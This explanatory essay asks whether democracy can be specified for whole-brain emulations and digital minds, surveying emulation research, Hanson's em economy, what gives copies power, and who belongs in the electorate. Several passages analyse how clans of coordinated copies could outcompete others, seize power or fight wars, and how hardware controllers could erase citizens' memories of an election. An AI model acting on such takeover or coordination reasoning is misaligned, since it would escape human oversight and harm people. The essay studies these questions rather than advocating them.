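# Political systems for whole-brain emulations and digital minds: can democracy be specified when power is not fixed in advance?

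## How the question arose and what its terms mean

A whole-brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one, but philosophers, economists and neuroscientists have written about the idea because a successful emulation would be a person running as software, whom an operator could copy, pause, speed up, store or sell. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a person an "em", and others now use the term too.

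Today's democracy depends on some facts about human bodies. Raising a new voter takes almost two decades, and no candidate can make a thousand copies of a supporter in the week before an election. The electorate, the set of beings entitled to vote, therefore changes slowly, and those who draft a constitution can guess fairly well whom it will govern. These facts would no longer hold for whole-brain emulations (ems). Could anyone still specify a political system for ems, especially a democracy, without knowing how many there will be or how much each will be able to do?

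### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that making an em would take. First, researchers record a living brain to learn how its cells behave, using electrodes or fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active. Second, they map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors, producing a complete wiring diagram called a connectome. Third, modellers turn the diagram into equations, adjust them until the artificial neurons fire as the recorded ones did, and run the result in a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

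Much of the difficulty lies between the map and the equations. A connectome shows which neurons touch and how often. As the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, in *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), explains, it does not show how strong the signal is at a given contact, how learning changes that contact, or what a burst of a neuromodulator (a chemical that alters how many neurons respond) would do. Modellers have to fill in the rest. A common simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the cell as a leaking store of charge:

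$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, $V_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I(t)$ the current arriving from other neurons, $R$ the membrane's resistance and $\tau$ the time the charge takes to leak away. When $V$ reaches a threshold the neuron fires and $V$ resets. In the fly-brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2024, only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. The threshold, $R$ and $\tau$ have the same values in every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

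Specialists use "emulation" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. For Zanichelli and colleagues, a simulation produces the right outputs for given inputs by any means, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the original's internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

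This is also the main difference between an em and an AI of another design. A language model gets its dispositions from a large body of text and any further training its makers choose. An em would start with one person's memories, attachments, grudges and political opinions, and presumably a view on who owns that person's property. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. A generic emulation would fall between the two kinds, with a human architecture but no former life. Strictly speaking, it would not be an em, and it would have no earlier person's citizenship to inherit.

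The broader term "digital mind" means any mind that runs on a computer and may matter morally for its own sake, whether an em or an AI of another design. The definition includes "may" because people disagree about which programs matter morally, and a political system might have to take a position before anyone settles the dispute. Ems and other AIs belong in one category because the political trouble comes from running on a computer, whatever the mind's origin. Whoever controls the hardware can duplicate, halt or accelerate either kind. An instance is one running copy of a digital mind, and a clan is all the instances copied, directly or indirectly, from one original. Subjective speed is how much time a mind experiences per unit of calendar time. At ten times human speed, an em would experience a four-year parliamentary term as forty years.

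### Where brain emulation stands in late 2026

Researchers have produced about ten complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024, a consortium finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses (the contacts between neurons). In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) announced a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, which it calls the largest brain map to date. Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but have not finished tracing the cells. Coverage is much lower for mammals. The largest dense map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked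 only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Researchers have simulated far more neurons than they have mapped. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of biological time, which would take roughly ten hours to compute. But the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and cut the synapses per neuron to an average of 600, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. A simulation of a mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku used better biological data. It had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*, but like the Fudan model it did not come close to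 reproducing an individual.

The fly is the better test because modellers have its wiring diagram. In Shiu and colleagues' model, switching on the sugar-sensing neurons activates the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. When experimenters tested the model's predictions by activating neurons in living flies, some held and others failed. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems joined this model to an existing virtual body, released a video of the simulated fly walking, grooming itself and eating, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly.

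*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* rebuts that claim. The brain model runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. After each step, the program reads a small, hand-picked set of neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward". Pre-trained controllers then move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that job, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video.

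In *The digital sphinx*, a group at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the link until the creature walked. One peer reviewer objected that the result was not complete nonsense, because the worm's network may have supplied a genuine rhythm. Still, lifelike behaviour is evidently weak evidence about what goes on inside. That should worry any future registrar who has to decide whether an applicant for a vote is the person it claims to be. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, has called for agreed criteria for success.

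Human brain emulation lacks measurements more than it lacks computers. No one has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, spike by spike. The nearest attempts that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to catch single spikes. A human connectome would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) and, if made by electron microscopy, would still reveal little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse. Copying a living person is harder still. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who led a review covered in The Brighter Side of News article *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, points out that electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue and so cannot follow a brain as it changes.

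Stanford's Digital Brain Project avoids the problem by aiming instead to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). However well the model performs, it would be a simulation in the strict sense, because such scans do not resolve individual neurons.

Schons guesses that a well-validated emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva is three to eight years away. He expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily cost ten times as much and take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will shorten this greatly, because so much of the work is handling tissue, which is slow. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), also expects a few decades, but one of its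 investigators co-wrote the same report as Schons, so the agreement adds little evidence. The cost of running an em is about as uncertain as the date. Schons estimates that a human-scale model made of the simplest neurons would need 20,000 of today's processors. If ems needed that many, there would be only a handful, each dependent on whoever owned a data centre. If they needed a ten-thousandth as many, there could be large numbers of them.

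### The question on LessWrong

LessWrong is an online forum about rationality and the future of AI. A post there, *Ideas wanted*, took Hanson's world of copies as given and asked what would become of "one person, one vote" in it: whether anyone could preserve democratic government, whether anyone should, and how much of it. The post came from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, which planned to analyse the matter and wanted outside ideas first. To start the conversation it listed nine features that people claim for idealised democracy:

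1. It gives the government legitimacy.
2. It is fair and egalitarian, since each person has a single vote.
3. It aligns the interests of rulers with those of the ruled.
4. It is stable, because powerful groups can generally take power inside the system instead of overthrowing it.
5. It lets ideas about government compete.
6. It often leads to market economies, and so to wealth.
7. It often leads to welfare states, and so to happiness.
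8. It can do without some forms of coercion, such as restrictions on speech, that other systems need in order to last.
9. It keeps any one group from holding on to power indefinitely, which can reduce corruption, inefficiency and the private use of state power.

The author did not endorse the list, and in the comments called most of its claims somewhat, but only weakly, true. Readers still criticised it. One said that monarchy also confers legitimacy if people agree that it does, offered China as a counterexample on markets, and wanted to design forms of self-organisation for ems from scratch. The author preferred to start from existing systems, to avoid committing too early to "a fantastic-sounding idea". One reply was that people who start from what works for biological humans may never get far from it.

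The nine items are of different kinds, though both sides in that exchange treat them as the same. Fairness is a standard for judging a system, stability is a prediction about how the system will behave, and wealth and welfare are results that democracies may have had for reasons peculiar to human economies. Those results might not follow where workers can be software.

### The off switch

One short comment goes deeper than the quarrel over the list. Its writer meets the word "democracy" by flicking an imaginary off switch, and then explains: political systems are about power, and until somebody is explicit about the power ems will have, specifically in the physical world, the question is too ill-defined to answer. Spelled out, the argument seems to be this:

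1. A political system arranges power among parties who already have some.
2. Which system can work among them depends on what each could do if it refused to go along.
3. Nobody has said what ems could do if they refused. They might live on servers that any technician can switch off, or they might run the power stations.
4. So nobody can yet say which political system would suit them.

Premise 3 is true. (Another reader replied that elections are a way of measuring strength, but that is a separate argument.) The argument is weak in premise 2 and the conclusion, where "work" and "suit" can mean that a system would be right, that it would last, or that somebody could write it down beforehand. The answer is different for each meaning, and explaining why requires three definitions.

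Power is the ability to get one's way against resistance, through force, wealth, numbers or control of hardware. Legitimacy is the right to rule. Some of the commenters use the word differently, for the public's belief that a government has that right. This belief is a source of power, but a government can have it without having the right to rule. An arrangement is self-enforcing if every party strong enough to break it prefers to keep it. Let $K_i$ be what party $i$ expects from keeping the arrangement, and $B_i$ what it expects from breaking it, after subtracting its losses from the fight. The arrangement is self-enforcing when $K_i > B_i$ for every such party.

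Suppose a company hosts a thousand ems, can halt any of them at will, and has agreed to obey a council they elect. The company's power to halt the ems does not settle whether it is right for them to have the council. If that power showed that they had no claim to a vote, the same reasoning would have justified every slave state strong enough to survive. There are more careful arguments that legitimate rule depends on some balance of power, but they are arguments about justice and need premises beyond the fact of who holds power.

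The objection is correct, however, about whether the council would last. Suppose the company earns 100 a year from the ems' work while the council exists, but would earn only 80 if it abolished the council, because resentful ems work badly (the figures are invented). The company then keeps its word, even though the ems could not force it to. If it later finds other workers and would earn 120 without the council, the company will abolish the council, even though the charter is the same as before. No one can tell whether the council is self-enforcing without knowing these figures.

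But a drafter can write a constitution without knowing them, because a rule can take an unknown quantity as an input. The framers of the United States Constitution could not know how many people would live in each state a century later, so they ordered a count every ten years and tied the seats in the House of Representatives to the result. A drafter could do the same for ems, with rules that depend on how many instances are running or on who controls the servers. The objection is therefore too strong, because ignorance about power rules out a fixed answer but not a conditional one. The American rule was well defined, but it still failed for most of the 1920s because too few of the people who could block it wanted to keep it. The 1920 census had shown people moving to the cities, members from rural states stood to lose seats, and Congress passed no new apportionment law until 1929.

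## What gives a digital mind power

What ems could do if they refused to obey depends on how many are running, how fast they think, what they earn, who owns the computers, who can shut those computers down, and whether copies act together. A million ems on someone else's server may well be weaker than ten who own a power station. All six factors can change much faster for ems than for humans, which is most of the difficulty in drafting a political system for them.

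### Numbers

Hardware limits the number of instances of a digital mind. A new copy of an emulation starts with everything the original knew, so nobody has to raise or educate it. Hanson (1994) concluded in *If Uploads Come First* that the population could grow as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies, provided someone paid for them.

If a population of $N_0$ doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it numbers

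$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Suppose 1,000 ems double in number every month. After 23 months there would be $1{,}000 \times 2^{23}$, or about 8.39 billion, slightly more than the 8.3 billion humans alive today. A month later they would outnumber humans two to one, and a parliament elected at the start would be halfway through a four-year term.

Hanson's first reason for expecting doubling times of this order is historical. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, and that growth sped up by a factor of 60 to 250 at each of the last two great transitions. He says another such jump would give a doubling time of a week to a month, though his own figures give about three weeks to three months. Two past transitions, one of them prehistoric, are weak evidence for a forecast. His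 second reason is that factories might be able to duplicate their own mass in a few weeks. This is more direct, but it applies only to factories that can make all their own parts, and a chip plant today takes years to build.

At Schons's figure of 20,000 processors per em, 8.39 billion ems would need about 168 trillion processors. The illustration is therefore possible only if the cost of running an em falls enormously.

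A population of digital minds can also shrink within hours. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that an operator can delete a mind and immediately replace it with a newer edition, and that economic pressure could make this very frequent. A large population gives its members little power of their own if someone else decides which instances run.

### Speed

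An operator can use the same hardware to run more minds or faster ones. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy staffed by ems, Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an em is about proportional to its speed. He thinks this probably holds from a millionth of human speed to at least a million times human speed, because a brain model consists of many small parts working in parallel. An operator can therefore speed it up by dividing the work among more hardware.

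Let $s$ be an em's speed relative to a human's, $c$ the cost of the processing needed for human speed, and $m$ the cost of the memory that stores the em's mind, which does not depend on speed. A budget $B$ then pays for

$$n = \frac{B}{m + c\,s}$$

instances. While memory is a small part of the cost, $n \times s$ is nearly constant. The budget that runs 1,000 ems at human speed will run 100 at ten times human speed, or one at a thousand times. The total amount of thinking per day is the same in each case. But 1,000 ems can attend 1,000 meetings (and, under "one em, one vote", cast 1,000 votes), while a single fast em can plan for years before anyone else has finished breakfast.

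The cost of running an emulation stops being proportional to its speed at very high and very low speeds. Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increase in speed to cost more as hardware approaches the limits of technology. When emulations run slowly enough, memory becomes the main cost. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's estimate that memory costs as much as processing at somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Even at a millionth, which allows the fewest emulations, the budget for one human-speed emulation would support half a million slow ones, each experiencing a four-year parliamentary term as about two minutes.

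For an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, a four-year term of office lasts 4,000 subjective years. While a human minister slept for eight hours, an emulated minister would have about eleven subjective months to prepare for the next day. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations because a leader can run faster than everyone being led.

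Physics limits the advantage. An em at this speed reacts about a thousand times faster than a human, in perhaps a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 kilometres. Because a message and its reply must both travel in that time, two such ems can converse naturally only within about 15 kilometres of each other. The members of a fast government would therefore have to run close together, where one power cut could stop them all. Physical work also does not speed up with the mind directing it. In 1994 Hanson expected that extra speed would often gain early ems too little to justify its cost, because their co-workers and machinery would be running at a human pace. But an em can speed up almost at once if it gets access to more hardware, and it slows down again when it loses that access.

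### Wages

Most people today have some power because they can withhold their labour, and Hanson argues that an individual em would have little power of this kind. In *Brain emulation economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), he states that wages would quickly fall to an em's subsistence level, roughly the cost of keeping its hardware running. His 1994 article derives this result from the decision of one em, a contract lawyer.

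Suppose an em who works as a contract lawyer has no particular wish for more copies of herself, but an investor offers to lend a copy the price of its hardware. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life she considers worth living. When the copy starts work, the supply of contract lawyers rises by one and the wage falls slightly. If the wage is still above her minimum, she or the copy accepts the next offer. This continues until the wage reaches the lowest level that any capable em will tolerate. Even if most lawyers refuse to make copies, the wage falls just as far, because the few who agree can supply the whole market. By the end, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of one person.

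Hanson gave Gizmodo a list of what would make up an em's wage, which amounts to

$$w \approx r + \frac{T}{n} + p$$

Here $r$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware, $T$ the cost of training an em for the job, $n$ the number of trained copies, and $p$ any extra amount needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. In an invented example that ignores $p$, hardware costs 10,000 a year and training costs 1,000,000, charged to a single year. The wage is then 110,000 with ten copies and 10,001 with a million, although each worker is equally skilled in both cases.

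*The Age of Em* estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs, and researchers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of hardware cost. Emulations (ems) on such wages need not go hungry or feel pain, since virtual comforts are cheap. But they have almost nothing left to save, and an employer can replace a striker with a copy of the same worker made the day before. The power to strike would therefore belong to the clan, meaning all the copies of one scanned human, if its members would strike together.

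Hanson also expects wages to make up a larger share of world income. Labour would gain little from this, because an em on a subsistence wage spends nearly all of it on hardware and energy. Most of the money ends up with whoever owns those.

Biological humans would fare worse as workers, because they cannot live on a wage that only covers the cost of running a processor. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument about AI that could do all human work, which is that adding workers reduces what each one contributes if some essential input is scarce and investment cannot quickly expand it. Humans who owned land or shares in computer factories could still become very rich. In 1994, Hanson advised people to acquire assets other than their own ability to work.

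### Doubts about Hanson's economy

Hanson assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, which leaves a long period when em labour is in demand. This assumption looks doubtful in 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the AI company Anthropic rated its Claude model as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervised. Anthropic was rating its own product, and the figure covers only one kind of work. Still, Schons does not expect a human emulation until the late 2040s, which gives other kinds of AI about two more decades to improve first.

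Even if ems came first, their lead might be short. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, took an estimate that human-level AI was at most four centuries away, multiplied it by fewer than 10,000 researchers, and got at most 4 million person-years of work. Cheap ems could do that easily. (At 1,000 times human speed, 4,000 of them would need a year.) Hanson rejects person-years as the measure but accepts that AI might follow within a calendar year or two. He replies that typical ems could experience thousands of subjective years in that time, long enough for civilisations to rise and fall. That may be a good answer for the ems, but a human legislature would still have only a year or two before AI followed.

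If AI comes before ems, much of the wage argument still applies, but to AI systems, because the only fact about emulated brains it relies on is that they are easy to copy. Ems might then be too expensive to employ.

The economist Bryan Caplan raises a different objection at Econlib (2016): Hanson infers how ems will behave from how humans behave, yet also says that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans will have many copies. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics content to serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the reverse of the truth. Hanson had conceded part of this in 1994, when he predicted that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". The point matters more for politics than for wages, because an electorate chosen for docility might hold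 every formal power and never use it against an employer.

Regulation might also prevent the fall in wages. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He grants that strong global limits on copying could keep wages up, but thinks the surveillance needed would be hard to manage. Yet ems would make surveillance much easier, since, as Shulman notes, a state could run one loyal police copy for each of its other residents. Shulman's own doubt is about rivalry between states. A country that limited copying might fall behind one that did not, and with economies doubling in weeks, this would happen quickly.

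Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, draws heavily on *The Age of Em* but finds it overly specific and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with it. That criticism seems fair for the book's predictions about religion or office life. The wage argument, however, requires only cheap copying, a few capable people willing to be copied, rivals who cannot agree to fix a price, and no effective law against any of this. Politics will partly determine whether those conditions hold, so a constitution cannot simply take the wage as given.

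### Hardware and the off switch

Ownership of a server is a legal claim that lasts as long as courts or other people respect it. A technician or an intruder who doesn't own the server may still control it, meaning they have the physical ability to start, stop or alter what runs on it.

Whoever runs a digital mind's environment can control it in subtler ways than switching it off. Karnofsky describes someone who runs a whole community's virtual environment and programs it to return to an earlier state, citizens included, whenever a chosen fact changes, such as who is in power. The citizens could vote the ruler out and then have no memory of doing so. He adds that the same technique could protect basic rights permanently. Either arrangement lasts until someone outside gets into the server or destroys it.

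Several things limit the power to switch ems off. Hanson reckons that ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so a halted em loses very little if a friend elsewhere has its recent archive and spare hardware to run it. Halting ems also costs their host whatever they were earning, as it did the company in the earlier example of the elected council. Ems who operate the power supply may be able to make threats of their own. A party is in the strongest position when it holds the only copy of an em and can do without that em's work.

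Control of computing hardware can change much faster than legal ownership, because someone can take control by stealing a password. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over processor time, but more likely to upset the balance between states if processor time is easy to steal. Thieves might also steal the minds themselves. Hanson imagined in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates could end up with millions of enslaved copies, and suggested that emulations might want physical skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in.

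### Copies that act as one

A million copies of one person might find it easier to organise a revolt than a million strangers, who have trouble because each would prefer the others to take the risks. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers what would happen if copies were willing to give up their own existence for a shared goal. He calls a group of related emulations willing to do this a superorganism, and argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that care mainly about themselves.

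A superorganism gains part of its advantage in ordinary work. People are tired, bored or distracted for much of the day, but a superorganism can save a member at its most alert, copy that state whenever a short job comes in, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over on tasks of less than an hour. An em that cared about its own survival would try to escape deletion. A larger gain might come from training. The superorganism can try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. The benefits accumulate, and no human school could run the same experiment.

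Loyalty is also more dependable in a superorganism. Copies ordinarily drift apart as their experiences differ, and those running at high speed have plenty of time to do so in a calendar year. Members of a superorganism agree to be deleted after a short period of service and replaced by fresh copies of the same tested state. The clan can also avoid flooding the market with its own labour without needing patents or copyright and a court to enforce them.

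Shulman thinks the kinds of people who already exist could show this devotion. Some believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and to them deleting a copy made last night may seem like forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of the philosophers asked accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman notes that the duplicate in this case replaces the original rather than living alongside it. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death.

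A subsistence economy turns a small advantage into a large one. If ordinary ems earn just enough to rent their hardware, and a superorganism gets 10% more work out of the same machines (an invented figure), it can offer 10% more rent. Once rents rise, the ordinary ems can no longer afford their hardware. A government could forbid these methods, but Shulman expects that any country permitting them would grow faster and might come to dominate the rest.

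It might also be readier to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. For self-concerned individuals that means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware, and its members would see little difference from the deletions of a normal working day. (The case assumes that the archives survive.)

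In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values have more drawbacks and fewer benefits than Shulman supposes. Animals and human organisations coordinate closely on small scales and much less on large ones. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central em, no worker has time to adapt to a particular job, and there may be no way to merge the lessons of many specialists into one mind. He also thinks that property, contracts and trade deliver most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Accepting such a bargain demands less of an em than devotion to a clan. Hanson says Shulman has shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than ours.

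Hanson himself expects most ems to be temporary copies that end after a short task, so the two disagree less about deletion than about whether anything beyond a contract is needed. Hanson's view that contracts are enough seems right for commerce, but it is weaker for a coup or a war, where no court stands above the parties to enforce a contract. Still, his point about learning implies a limit on what a clan can do. Resetting workers suits guards and soldiers with standard duties much better than scientists or ministers, who have to remember earlier years. A clan might therefore be much better at seizing power than at using it.

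These points also apply beyond brain emulations. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk at Oxford, Shulman (2010) made the same case for intelligent software in general.

### Three distributions of power

These sources of power could combine in many ways, but three combinations are useful for testing a constitution because refusing to obey means something different in each.

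If a few owners control the hardware that runs emulations (ems), they can switch the ems off. The ems may be numerous and fast, but only for as long as the owners allow it. Their only leverage is the value of their work, and the owners can train replacements. Hanson warned in 1994 that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because sharply segregated classes have a history of rebelling. But these ems would have to gain control of some hardware before they could rebel.

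Companies already run large numbers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, in a similar arrangement. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, and that the company said it screened every action before it took effect. These figures are evidence of how many programs one operator can run and monitor together, but not of whether the programs are minds.

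In the second distribution, hardware ownership is spread widely among the ems. Each has a machine, or a share in one that no single party can halt, and keeps its archives with people it trusts. To coerce these ems, a government would need the cooperation of many of them, much as human governments need the cooperation of many of their citizens. Familiar democratic institutions have the best chance of working as they do now under this distribution, though a rich em could still buy hardware and fill it with copies.

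In the third case, a few clans dominate. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, and in 1994 he thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. Large earnings would not be enough to make a clan dominant, because members living at subsistence would spend their earnings on rent. The clan would also need to own hardware, or hold positions that would let it seize hardware, and its members would have to act together. If they did, the clans would be the parties to any constitution, and an individual em would have very little bargaining power.

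The same machines, running at the same speed and producing the same output, are compatible with all three. Suppose a million ems each produce 100 a year on hardware that rents for 95 (again, invented figures). If outside owners hold the hardware and the ems are free tenants, the owners collect 95 million and the ems keep 5 million. If the law makes the ems slaves, the owners get all 100 million, about 5% more, which is why Hanson says that low wages remove most of the profit from slavery. If the ems own the hardware in equal shares, each receives 100. If four clans own it, their treasuries receive the 100 million.

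The machinery alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* leaves it to "local politics" whether cheap machine minds are illegal residents, slaves, tenants whom a landlord can evict, or debtors whom a lender can repossess. Whoever pays for the first scans and data centres will want the returns, and an em that begins life owing money for its own hardware may never clear the debt on a subsistence wage. Wide ownership would therefore probably require a deliberate rule, such as one giving every new copy some starting capital. Hanson doubts that anyone could enforce a generous rule of that kind without harsh worldwide policing, because cheap workers would be so profitable on the black market.

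Technology makes some outcomes more likely than others. Hanson argues that who benefits depends partly on whether computers, scans or cell models are ready last. If computers come last, people can see the change coming and many can take part, whereas if cell models come last, the change is sudden and a few people gain most. Eckersley and Sandberg prefer emulation to arrive while computers are still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. Weak computer security would make wide ownership hard to sustain even where the law required it. But two countries that bought identical hardware at the same time could still distribute power differently if one let data-centre operators own the minds they ran and the other did not.

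## Who would belong to the electorate

A law on who may own digital minds has to come from a legislature, which needs an electorate. Suppose a country has 10 million adult humans and 30 million ems, and holds a referendum on letting ems vote. Seventy per cent of the humans oppose the proposal, and 90% of the ems support it. If only humans take part, it loses by 7 million votes to 3 million. If everyone takes part, it wins by 30 million to 10 million. Both results are majority decisions, and a second referendum to choose between them would not help, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

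Political theorists call this the boundary problem, a name that *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) traces to Frederick Whelan. Arrhenius notes that Robert Dahl called it "the problem of inclusion". Whelan thought democratic theory could not solve the problem, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so the group must already be defined. Joseph Schumpeter had accepted this in 1942, holding that every people must define itself and that a society can exclude voters by race or sex and still be democratic, even if we dislike it. Dahl replied that, on this view, Britain was arguably a democracy at the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote.

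Song argues that Whelan's problem is insoluble only if democracy is merely a procedure. If people value the procedure because it treats them as equals, they can ask, before anyone votes, which electorate would treat people as equals. This seems right, but people disagree about what equality requires, so the dispute would shift to that question. It also matters that they ask, because a country can be rated fully democratic while excluding many of its adults. Song reports that the Polity IV index, which political scientists use to measure democracy, rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, more than a century before Swiss women could vote in national elections. The index requires only that a fifth of the population have the franchise. The invented country could exclude all 30 million ems and still meet that requirement, since its human voters are a quarter of its adults.

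### Everyone whose interests are affected

Dahl wrote in 1970 that the best general rule was probably to include everyone affected by a government's decisions. Robert Goodin found this rule circular, because who is affected depends on what the government decides, and that depends on who votes. His solution, as Song describes it, is to include anyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible ballot, which means more or less everybody in the world.

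Ems would easily qualify under a rule that gives a vote to "anyone who might be affected", since an electricity tax raises the price of an em's existence and copyright law may decide whether it owns its own mind. But the rule also covers minds that do not exist yet. In a vote on whether a company may make a million copies of one accountant, nobody would have more at stake than the copies, who will exist only if the proposal passes. Either someone would have to vote on their behalf, a role the company would no doubt want, or the rule would exclude the beings the decision affects most. Human democracies face a similar problem with future generations, but the next generation will arrive whichever party wins, and nobody can choose to create a particular million of its members.

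One way to restrain the rule is to make each person's influence proportional to their stake. Song describes a proposal of this kind by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, and objects that it could give Latin Americans a greater voice than United States citizens in American trade policy. If an em's stake in a law grows with the time it experiences, an em running at 1,000 times human speed would count as much as 1,000 humans. Since total subjective time depends roughly on the hardware budget, political influence would track that budget, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey almost certainly did not want.

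Membership in the electorate also depends on what counts as having an interest, since even a thermostat or a virus has a goal in some thin sense. On the conventional view, an AI qualifies for inclusion if a political unit's decisions affect it, or subject it to law, in the relevant way. *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers what else must be true of the AI itself, and distinguishes patiency from agency. A political patient is a being whose interests deserve political concern for its own sake, which plausibly requires conscious experience. A political agent can judge and act politically. Babies are patients but not agents, and the same would perhaps be true of a digital mind that could suffer but could not follow an argument. A system that argued well about tax policy but felt nothing might be an agent but not a patient.

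A vote seems to require both agency (the ability to make one's own choices) and patiency (having interests that matter morally). If a being has interests but can't choose for itself, whoever guides its choice controls its vote. An agent without interests of its own has nothing for a vote to protect. A whole-brain emulation that faithfully reproduces an ordinary adult should meet both requirements, because the adult did. Other AI systems need separate evidence for each, because even good evidence of agency is not evidence of patiency.

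### Everyone subject to the laws

Under a different rule, membership in the electorate depends on who has to obey. Abizadeh (2008) applied this rule to immigration in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, asking to whom a state must justify its border controls. The usual answer is its own members, but Abizadeh argues against it.

1. Coercion invades a person's autonomy by making her an instrument of someone else's will.
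2. A state may therefore coerce people only if it justifies doing so to them, and in a democracy that means giving them a right to take part in the decision.
3. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens.
4. So foreigners have a right to take part in deciding on border controls.

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, disputes the third premise by distinguishing coercing someone from preventing her from doing something. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, explains Miller's distinction this way: a state that turns a migrant away stops her from doing one particular thing but leaves her other options open, and does not make her do anything. Miller says prevention may restrict her freedom but gives her no claim to a vote. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, disagrees and repeats that everyone subject to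 a border regime, including foreigners, must have a right to participate in making it.

Whoever is right about migrants, Miller's distinction between preventing and forcing is of little use to a government that wants to exclude its resident ems. A foreigner refused entry to France still has a life elsewhere, but an em that no data centre will host has no life anywhere until an operator agrees to host it. Someone who controls an em's whole environment can also force it to do one thing by preventing it from doing anything else. The distinction has more force against an em that is living well in Canada and wants to move its processing to a cheaper server in France.

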